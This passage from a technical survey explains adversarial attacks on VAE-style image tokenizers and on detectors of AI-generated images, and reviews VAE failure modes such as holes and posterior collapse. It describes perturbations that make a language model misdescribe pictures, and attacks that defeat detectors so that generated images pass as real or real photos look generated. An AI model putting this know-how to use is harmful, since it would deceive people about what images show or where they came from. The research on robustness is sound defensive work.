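$$\max_{\delta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert h_i(x+\delta)-h_i(x)\rVert^2$$

where h_i is the vector at position i before the model replaces it. Measuring the distance after the replacement made the attack weaker. With a limit of 4/255 per pixel, a classifier that uses the smaller version of TiTok kept 50.2% accuracy against that attack, but only 37.8% when the distance used the original vectors. An attack on the whole classifier, using the correct labels, reduced the accuracy to zero, so the tokenizer attack was cheaper to run but not as strong.

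The attack can also target a chosen image by moving the vectors towards that image's vectors. With a limit of 8/255, the reconstructions from UniTok visibly overlapped with the target image. A limit of 4/255 was enough to change how a language model described a picture. It described a still life of fruit as a Samoyed dog resting among autumn leaves, and a train at a station as a panda in a zoo. The attacker needed only the tokenizer, not the language model. This is similar to the kitten scenario of Kos and colleagues, with a language model as the receiver.

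To defend the tokenizers, Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained the encoder so that its vectors for an altered image match the original encoder's vectors for the clean one. They kept the token list and everything after it fixed, so the new encoder can replace the old one in existing systems. They trained for one pass through ImageNet. The table gives average accuracy over several datasets against attacks on the whole system, before and after training with a limit of 8/255.

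| Task | Encoder | No attack | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and image search with TiTok | original | 77.3% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| | retrained | 72.2% | 55.2% | 38.3% |
| Classification with UniTok | original | 84.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | retrained | 77.8% | 65.1% | 50.1% |
| Questions about images with UniTok | original | 66.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| | retrained | 59.1% | 47.1% | 39.4% |

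Rounding the code helps here. In the toy with whole-number codes, a perturbation of up to 0.098 to the input (2, 0) doesn't change the output. If training reduced the weight on x₂ from 5 to 1, this limit would rise to 0.5/√2, or about 0.354. A real tokenizer's output is also unchanged as long as each vector stays nearest to the same codebook entry.

Training at a higher limit improves robustness but lowers accuracy on clean images. For TiTok, increasing the training limit from 4/255 to 16/255 raised average accuracy under a 4/255 attack from 27.0% to 40.6%, but lowered average accuracy without an attack from 74.6% to 63.5%. Training the whole classifier on labelled attacks worked better on the classification task it was trained for, but on two image-search tasks, accuracy without an attack fell from about 70% to 32% and 15%.

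Bhagwatkar and colleagues report slightly better accuracy when the encoder trains on a larger dataset, CC3M, instead of ImageNet, but this result needs correcting. Its ImageNet figures match those given elsewhere in the paper for the smaller TiTok, and its CC3M figures match those for the larger one. When the larger model is used for both datasets, training on ImageNet gives slightly better accuracy on average.

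They also give no reconstruction errors for the retrained encoders, so any loss in image quality is unknown. They suggest that such perturbations could also protect pictures from editing, but since their retraining worked, an editor might use it to undo that protection.

### Detecting generated images by their reconstruction

AEROBLADE (Ricker et al., 2024) detects generated images by measuring how well an autoencoder reconstructs an image. A latent diffusion model produces every image through its decoder, so its autoencoder can usually reconstruct such an image almost unchanged. A real photograph contains fine detail that the decoder can't produce exactly. In the toy example, every generated image lies on the first axis and has no reconstruction error, while a photograph such as (2, 0.2) has an error of 1.02.

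The detector therefore reverses the rule of the anomaly detectors and treats a low error as suspicious. Because it doesn't know which generator made an image, it tries the autoencoders of several and keeps the smallest error:

$$\Delta(x) = \min_i\; d\big(x,\, D_i(E_i(x))\big)$$

where E_i and D_i are the encoder and decoder of generator i, and d is a distance between images. Nobody has to train anything, and adding a new generator only requires its autoencoder.

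Ricker and colleagues tested it on 1,000 real photographs and 1,000 images from each of seven generators. They measured average precision, which is 1 when every generated image ranks above every real one and about 0.5 for random guessing with equal numbers of each. The table gives results for three generators, using a distance based on one layer of LPIPS.

| Autoencoder used | Stable Diffusion 1.5 images | Stable Diffusion 2.1 images | Midjourney 5 images |
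|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 0.991 | 0.777 | 0.933 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.722 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 0.552 | 0.623 | 0.882 |
| Smallest error of the three | 0.978 | 0.994 | 0.997 |

The matching autoencoder gives the best results, but taking the smallest error across autoencoders is nearly as good. Midjourney doesn't publish its autoencoder, but the one from Stable Diffusion 2 worked almost perfectly on Midjourney's images, which suggests that the two are similar.

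Detection depends heavily on the distance measure. With squared error instead of LPIPS, average precision ranged from 0.53 to 0.89 across the seven generators. Simple generated images such as logos are also harder to detect, because autoencoders reconstruct simple real images well too.

### What small perturbations do to the detectors

The detector measures a small difference, so a small perturbation can erase it. In Ricker and colleagues' test, most errors for both kinds of image were below 0.06 on the LPIPS scale they used. In the toy example, moving a generated image 0.1 off the first axis raises its error from 0 to 0.51.

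Demchenko and colleagues tested AEROBLADE and two newer detectors, HFI and RDD. HFI subtracts the reconstruction error of a blurred copy from that of the image, so mainly fine detail counts. RDD also compares the image with a rotated copy, because rotation makes a generated image harder to reconstruct but hardly affects a real one. The researchers used 100 real photographs and 300 images generated by Midjourney, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. They altered only the generated images, with limits on the change per pixel ranging from 1/255 to 10/255.

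With perturbations of 3/255 or 4/255, the AUROC of all three detectors generally fell to 0.5 or below, no better than guessing. RDD did slightly better than the other two. The perturbations also worked when the detector used a different autoencoder from the one the researchers attacked. Light JPEG compression or blur restored a little of the detectors' performance, but stronger compression or blur removed that benefit.

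Demchenko and colleagues' measurements only partly support their claim that the perturbations are imperceptible. At 3/255, the altered images had a high SSIM with the originals, about 0.96, but their LPIPS distance was about 0.24 for perturbations aimed at the code and 0.38 for those aimed at the reconstruction error. The autoencoders that Yue and colleagues tested change photographs by LPIPS distances of only 0.03 to 0.13, although different versions of LPIPS make this comparison rough.

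Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, attacked AEROBLADE, as well as DIRE and LaRE², which also run part of the diffusion model. They used 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images for each of four generators. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, every detector's accuracy fell to nearly 0%. Even at 1/255, AEROBLADE's accuracy was only about 20%.

An accuracy near 0% means that the attack made the detectors mistake generated images for real ones and real images for generated ones. Altering only the generated images could not have pushed accuracy much below 50%, because the detectors would still have recognised the real ones. An attacker can therefore also make a genuine photograph look AI-generated, which could help someone discredit it.

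When Jiang and colleagues made the perturbations with one detector and tested them on another, with a different generator, average accuracy was between 49% and 52%. The attacked detectors tended to put every image in the same class, which gives 50% on a balanced test. Random noise within the same limit did less damage, leaving DIRE with about 85% accuracy on FLUX images and LaRE² with about 75%.

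They also measured how much the attack changed each detector's features relative to their original size. DIRE's features changed by about 90%. AEROBLADE's feature is the reconstruction error itself. An attacker who wants a real photograph to pass as generated can reduce its error by at most 100%, to zero, but one who wants to hide a generated image can raise its error by much more.

Standard defences helped little. Purification adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Even on unaltered images, it reduced accuracy to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE. The purifier is itself an image generator, so it tends to erase the traces that distinguish a real photograph from a generated one.

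Adversarial training gave LaRE² between 23% and 90% accuracy under attack, depending on the generator, but DIRE's accuracy stayed between 0 and 3.4%. The DIRE result may underestimate how much adversarial training can help. To save computation, Jiang and colleagues trained DIRE on small changes to its features instead of real attacks on the images, and real attacks may shift those features much more. AEROBLADE has no trained classifier, so adversarial training does not apply to it.

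An optional part of RDD seems more promising. It checks how well the diffusion model can remove noise from the image's code. On 100 Midjourney images, this check was close to guessing without an attack but became more reliable as the perturbation grew, because the altered codes moved away from those the diffusion model had learned. It helped much more against perturbations aimed at the code than against those aimed at the reconstruction error.

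Better autoencoders may weaken these detectors even without an attack. Demchenko and colleagues note that the autoencoders of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 generally have lower reconstruction errors than older ones. A detector that keeps the smallest error from several autoencoders then gives real photographs lower errors too, closer to those of generated images.

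## Is a bad reconstruction the same failure as a bad generated sample?

A VAE can reconstruct an existing image badly or generate a bad new image from a random code. The two failures involve different parts of the model, and a change that reduces one can increase the other.

### Two paths through the model

Reconstruction uses both the encoder and the decoder. Sampling never uses the encoder, because the code comes straight from the prior:

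$$\text{reconstruction: } x \to q(z|x) \to z \to g(z), \qquad \text{sampling: } p(z) \to z \to g(z)$$

A small change to the toy autoencoder gives a model that reconstructs well but samples badly. Suppose half of the training data lie at (−2, 0) and half at (2, 0), and the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1. The model reconstructs each point with an average error of about 0.08, and nearly all the codes the decoder receives in training lie within 0.3 of −2 or 2. But only about 7% of draws from a standard Gaussian prior land in those two ranges. A typical sample is (0.5, 0), which is unlike any of the training data.

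For the reverse case, where samples are good but reconstructions are bad, suppose the data follow a standard Gaussian along the first axis and the encoder returns −x₁. The samples (z, 0) match the data perfectly, but the model reconstructs the input (2, 0) as (−2, 0). Training would quickly correct this encoder, since it gets almost every training image wrong, but would not correct an error that appears only away from the training data. With the toy's usual encoder, x₁ + 5x₂, the samples are just as good, and the model still reconstructs the adversarial input (2, 0.2) as (3, 0).

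A model can also reconstruct a bad sample well. The toy model returns the sample (0.5, 0) almost unchanged, much as happens with the unfamiliar decoded images of Bouman and Heskes.

### Codes that do not fill the prior

The usual explanation for bad samples is a mismatch between the prior and the codes that the encoder uses for real data. The distribution of those codes is the aggregate posterior, the average of the posteriors of all N training inputs:

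$$q(z) = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} q(z|x_n)$$

Sampling draws codes from regions where the prior is high but q(z) is close to zero, even though the decoder has had almost no training there. Researchers often call these regions holes.

The KL term does not remove holes directly, because its average over the training data has two parts:

$$\frac1N\sum_n \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x_n)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = \frac1N\sum_n \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x_n)\,\|\,q(z)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

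The first part on the right measures how much the code reveals about which input it came from, and the second measures the mismatch. In the toy example with data at −2 and 2, the average KL term is about 3.81, of which 0.69 comes from telling the two points apart and 3.12 from the mismatch. If the data followed a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.995, the aggregate posterior would match the prior exactly, but the KL term would still be 2.30. A heavier KL weight therefore reduces holes partly by making the code less informative, which harms reconstruction.

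### Posterior collapse

In posterior collapse, the encoder returns the prior for every input and the decoder ignores the code. The aggregate posterior then equals the prior, so there are no holes, but the VAE can no longer reconstruct its inputs.

Suppose the data are single numbers from a standard Gaussian. A collapsed VAE can output 0 for every code and let the decoder's noise, with a standard deviation of 1, account for all the variation. Samples that include this noise follow the data distribution exactly, but the model reconstructs every input as 0. More generally, Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez prove in *Failure Modes of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks* (2020) that if the decoder adds independent Gaussian noise, complete collapse can be the best solution only for Gaussian data, and the model then learns the data distribution exactly.

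Photographs are not Gaussian, so a collapsed VAE of this type would produce the same blurred average for every code, with noise on top, and its samples would be as bad as its reconstructions. Collapse leaves samples unharmed mainly when the decoder can model complicated images without the code, for example by predicting each pixel from the ones before it. If only some code dimensions collapse, reconstructions lose the information those dimensions could have recorded, but samples are unaffected because the decoder ignores those dimensions.

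### When the best solution is a bad model

Yacoby and colleagues argue that holes are a symptom of a deeper problem. If a VAE had learned the data distribution exactly and its encoder returned the true posterior for every input, the aggregate posterior would equal the prior. A mismatch therefore means that the decoder, the encoder or both are wrong, and the training objective can itself prefer such a model. Up to a constant, the negative ELBO averaged over the data is

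$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{data}}(x)\,\|\,p(x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)\Big]$$

where p(x) is the distribution of the model's samples and p(z|x) is the true posterior. The first part is small when the samples are realistic. The second is small when the encoder's Gaussian fits the true posterior. Training can lower the sum by accepting worse samples in exchange for posteriors that are easier to fit.

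They expect serious damage to the samples only when two conditions hold together:

1. For a large share of the data, a Gaussian with independent dimensions fits the true posterior badly.
2. No other decoder describes the data well and has simpler posteriors.

They support this claim with experiments but do not prove that both conditions are necessary. The toy example with two data points shows how the first condition arises. A better decoder would return (−2, 0) for every negative code and (2, 0) for every positive one, and every sample would be correct. But the true posterior for (2, 0) would then be the positive half of a Gaussian, which no ordinary Gaussian matches.

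The experiments used two-dimensional data and mostly one-dimensional codes. Half of the training runs started from the correct model, so poor initialization could not explain a bad result. On data in several clusters around a circle, the VAE placed samples between the clusters. It scored 0.361 on a statistic that measures distance from the real data, where lower is better. A variant that draws several codes per input, and so allows more complicated posteriors, scored 0.057. On a figure-of-eight, where distant codes produce nearby points at the crossing, the VAE scored 0.066 and the variant 0.036. When the data met only one of the two conditions, the ordinary VAE did well.

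It is uncertain how often this happens with photographs. Yacoby and colleagues expect it for clustered image data when the code is very short, but they note that the conditions are hard to verify on real data, where the optimiser may cause larger errors.

### What this does to a VAE used as a filter

The same fault can weaken a VAE used as a filter in front of a classifier, because the filter has to separate data from noise and training with the ELBO can get this separation wrong. On data with a true noise variance of 0.01, Yacoby and colleagues estimated 0.014 when they fitted the variance after training and 0.020 when they trained it with the networks.

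The ELBO also tends to favour codes that are too long. For the figure-of-eight data, which need only one code number, the loss (lower is better) was −0.127 with one number and −0.260 with two. The extra number lets the VAE encode noise and the attacker's perturbation as if they were part of the data. If the toy had one code number for each coordinate, it would reconstruct (2, 0.2) perfectly but be useless as a filter.

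Yacoby and colleagues illustrate this with a perturbed point in two dimensions. The correct model moves the point back to the data, and the classifier labels it correctly. A model with a longer code and lower noise leaves the point almost where it was. They did not measure how often attacks succeed, and the attack targets the classifier's label, so the example is weak evidence about attacks on reconstructions.

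### Encoding the decoder's own samples

A sample has a known code, so one can check whether the encoder recovers it. Cemgil and colleagues write the chance of getting the new code z′ from the old code z as

$$Q(z'|z) = \int q(z'|\tilde x)\,p(\tilde x|z)\,d\tilde x$$

where x̃ is an image that the decoder produces from z. If the encoder returned the true posterior, codes drawn from the prior would still follow the prior after this round trip. With very little decoder noise, each code would also come back as itself. Cemgil and colleagues found that an ordinary VAE does not achieve this, since training adjusts the encoder only on the training images.

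*Embrace the Gap* (2022) proves that as the decoder's noise shrinks to zero, the best encoder's mean inverts the decoder and its variance goes to zero. This seems to contradict the claim above, but the proof concerns the best encoder for each input with the decoder fixed. A real encoder is a single network trained on a limited dataset, so it can be far from the best one on inputs it has never seen.

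If the toy's decoder adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both coordinates, the encoder's code typically misses the original by 0.51, because the weight of 5 multiplies the noise in x₂. An encoder that ignored x₂ would typically miss by 0.1.

The penalty that Cemgil and colleagues put on this inconsistency compares the new code with

$$\mathcal{N}\big(\rho z,\ (1-\rho^2)I\big)$$

where ρ sets how closely the codes must agree. Their main setting of 0.975 pulls the new code towards 0.975z, with an allowed spread of about 0.22 in each dimension. The penalty treats the decoder as fixed, so it acts on the encoder.

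The table compares results on Colour MNIST. The attack changes each pixel by at most 0.2 to make a classifier predict the wrong colour from the code. "Encoder trained further" is the paper's variant for a VAE that is already trained, and it keeps the decoder fixed.

| Model | Colour accuracy under attack | Squared reconstruction error | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 2.0% | 1,369 | 12.44 |
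| Trained with the penalty | 87.7% | 1,372 | 15.46 |
| Encoder trained further | 56.8% | 1,379 | 12.44 |

With the penalty, the VAE became much harder to attack but its FID got worse. Cemgil and colleagues suspect that constraining the encoder causes this trade-off. The two paths are separated most clearly in the last row, where the decoder and the FID did not change but the attack became much less effective. The quality of a VAE's samples is therefore a poor guide to how easy its encoder is to fool.

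### Does an attack send the code into a hole?

An adversarial input could reconstruct badly because its code lands in a hole, where the decoder has had no training. Its code could also land among those of another image, in which case the decoder works normally and returns a good picture of the wrong thing. In the toy example with data at −2 and 2, the outcome depends on the size of the perturbation. Starting from (2, 0), perturbations between 0.06 and about 0.73 put the code in the hole, and at about 0.73 it reaches the codes of the other point.

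A latent attack moves an input's code toward the code of a real image, so a successful attack ends in that image's region of the latent space. Kos and colleagues obtained clear zeros from other house numbers, which fits this. Their classifier attack on MNIST probably ended in holes more often, because it only had to make the classifier output the target label.

The evidence on whether untargeted attacks push codes into holes is mixed. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues found attacked codes of old people among those of young people, but they had picked examples whose reconstructions already looked young. Demchenko and colleagues saw altered codes move away from those that a diffusion model had learned, which suggests that the codes moved into holes.

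None of these tests directly measures how common such codes are in the training data. One could compute q(z) at each attacked code and compare it with the values for ordinary test images. This matters for defences because a detector of unusual codes could catch an attack that ends in a hole but would miss one that ends among the codes of another image.

### Small errors in generated codes

In an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, a mismatch with the prior no longer matters, because a diffusion model supplies the codes. But these codes contain small errors that the decoder has to tolerate.

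In *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual autoencoders tolerate sampling perturbations badly. In their two-dimensional example, an autoencoder with better reconstruction gave worse samples, even though the diffusion model trained on its codes also had a lower loss. The codes had collapsed into a needle-like shape, so a small sampling error moved a code outside that shape.

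They explain the collapse with an approximation of the reconstruction error for a small posterior standard deviation σ:

$$\lVert x-g(\mu)\rVert^2 + \sigma^2 T, \qquad T = \mathrm{Tr}\big(J_g J_g^{\top}\big)$$

where J_g is the decoder's Jacobian, so T measures how strongly the decoder reacts to changes in the code. If T is 25, a σ of 0.1 adds 0.25 to the error and a σ of 0.01 adds only 0.0025. With almost no KL penalty, training makes σ as small as it can, which leaves the decoder fragile.

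Their remedy drops the KL term and adds the penalty λ/σ², with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. The sum σ²T + λ/σ² is smallest when

$$\sigma = \left(\frac{\lambda}{T}\right)^{1/4}$$

With λ = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, σ is about 0.25 for T = 25 and 0.08 for T = 2,500. The posterior is therefore narrower where the decoder is more sensitive. A separate, very small penalty stops the codes from growing without limit.

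The next table compares the new penalty with different KL weights on ImageNet. The FID scores are for new images from a generator trained on each autoencoder's codes.

| Training of the autoencoder | Posterior variance σ² | PSNR of reconstructions ↑ | FID of generated images ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL weight 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 27.12 | 23.12 |
| KL weight 1 | 0.07 | 25.45 | 23.18 |
| KL weight 8 | 0.94 | 22.29 | 27.54 |
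| New penalty | 0.06 | 26.31 | 18.90 |

The new penalty gives the best generated images, but the autoencoder with almost no KL penalty reconstructs better. In four other comparisons, covering two autoencoders and two generators, the new penalty improved FID by 2.6 to 4.4 points but worsened PSNR by 0.8 to 0.9 decibels.

But variance alone seems not to explain the difference in the table. A KL weight of 1 gives almost the same variance as the new penalty, yet its generated images are no better than those at a weight of 10⁻⁶. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the KL term's rigid constraint, which does not adjust to how sensitive the decoder is. But the KL term contains −log σ², and their analysis shows that a penalty of this form also adapts to the decoder. The KL term also pulls the means towards 0, which packs the codes closer together, so the same noise could blur the differences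 between images more. Their comparison does not separate this effect from that of the variance.

### Measurements on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1

Bad generated images can also come from the diffusion model. *Geometric Decoupling* (Liang, Chen and Lai, 2026) compares images from ordinary prompts with images from prompts that break everyday rules, such as a flying penguin. They call the unusual prompts out-of-distribution, but no unfamiliar image goes through the encoder.

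They made small changes to each latent code, measured how the image responded, and found the direction that changed the image most. Local complexity measures how fast this direction turns as the code moves. Local scaling measures how much the generator stretches a small region of codes. They compared both with the amount of fine detail in the image's response.

Liang and colleagues found that the rank correlation between local complexity and fine detail in Stable Diffusion 3.5 was 0.41 with ordinary prompts and 0.08 with unusual ones. In FLUX.1 it fell less, from 0.45 to 0.27. The correlation between local scaling and fine detail stayed between 0.78 and 0.84 in both models. They conclude that with unusual prompts the generator's mapping bends sharply without producing useful detail, and that the regions where this happens cause sudden changes when someone edits an image.

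The ratio of local complexity to fine detail distinguished between images from the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.816. Local scaling reportedly failed at this, with an AUROC of 0.199, but reversing the score would give 0.801, so it is still useful.

They also moved gradually from one random starting noise to another and recorded the code the diffusion model produced at each step. The path between codes was 18.3% longer with unusual prompts, although its ends were only about 4% further apart. The largest jump was bigger with the unusual prompt in 57% of the paired trials, not much more than chance. They recorded the codes before decoding, so these results describe only the diffusion model. The image measurements treat the generator as a single function from code to image, so they don't show how much of the instability comes from the decoder either.

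### Four failures compared

The next table compares the failures. The classifier example is the one that labels an input B when x₁ + 20x₂ exceeds 2.5, and the bad sample comes from the toy example with data at −2 and 2.

| | Reconstruction attack | OOD input | Classifier adversarial example | Bad sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | a real input with a small, deliberate change | an unaltered input of an unfamiliar kind | a real input with a small, deliberate change | a code from the prior or a diffusion model |
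| Networks involved | encoder and decoder | encoder and decoder | classifier | decoder, and the diffusion model if there is one |
| Usual cause | the encoder overreacts to changes that the training data lack | the decoder cannot produce the input, or the encoder picks a poor code | the change pushes the input across a class boundary | the decoder has had no training near the code |
| Sign of failure | the output differs greatly from the clean reconstruction | the output differs greatly from the input | the label is wrong | the output does not resemble the training data |
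| Toy example | (2, 0.2) comes back as (3, 0) | (2, 3) comes back as (17, 0) | a change of 0.025 to (2, 0) turns label A into B | the code 0.5 decodes to (0.5, 0) |
| Possible remedy | a smoother encoder, or a better code at test time | more varied training data | adversarial training of the classifier | a prior that fits the codes, or a decoder that tolerates small errors |
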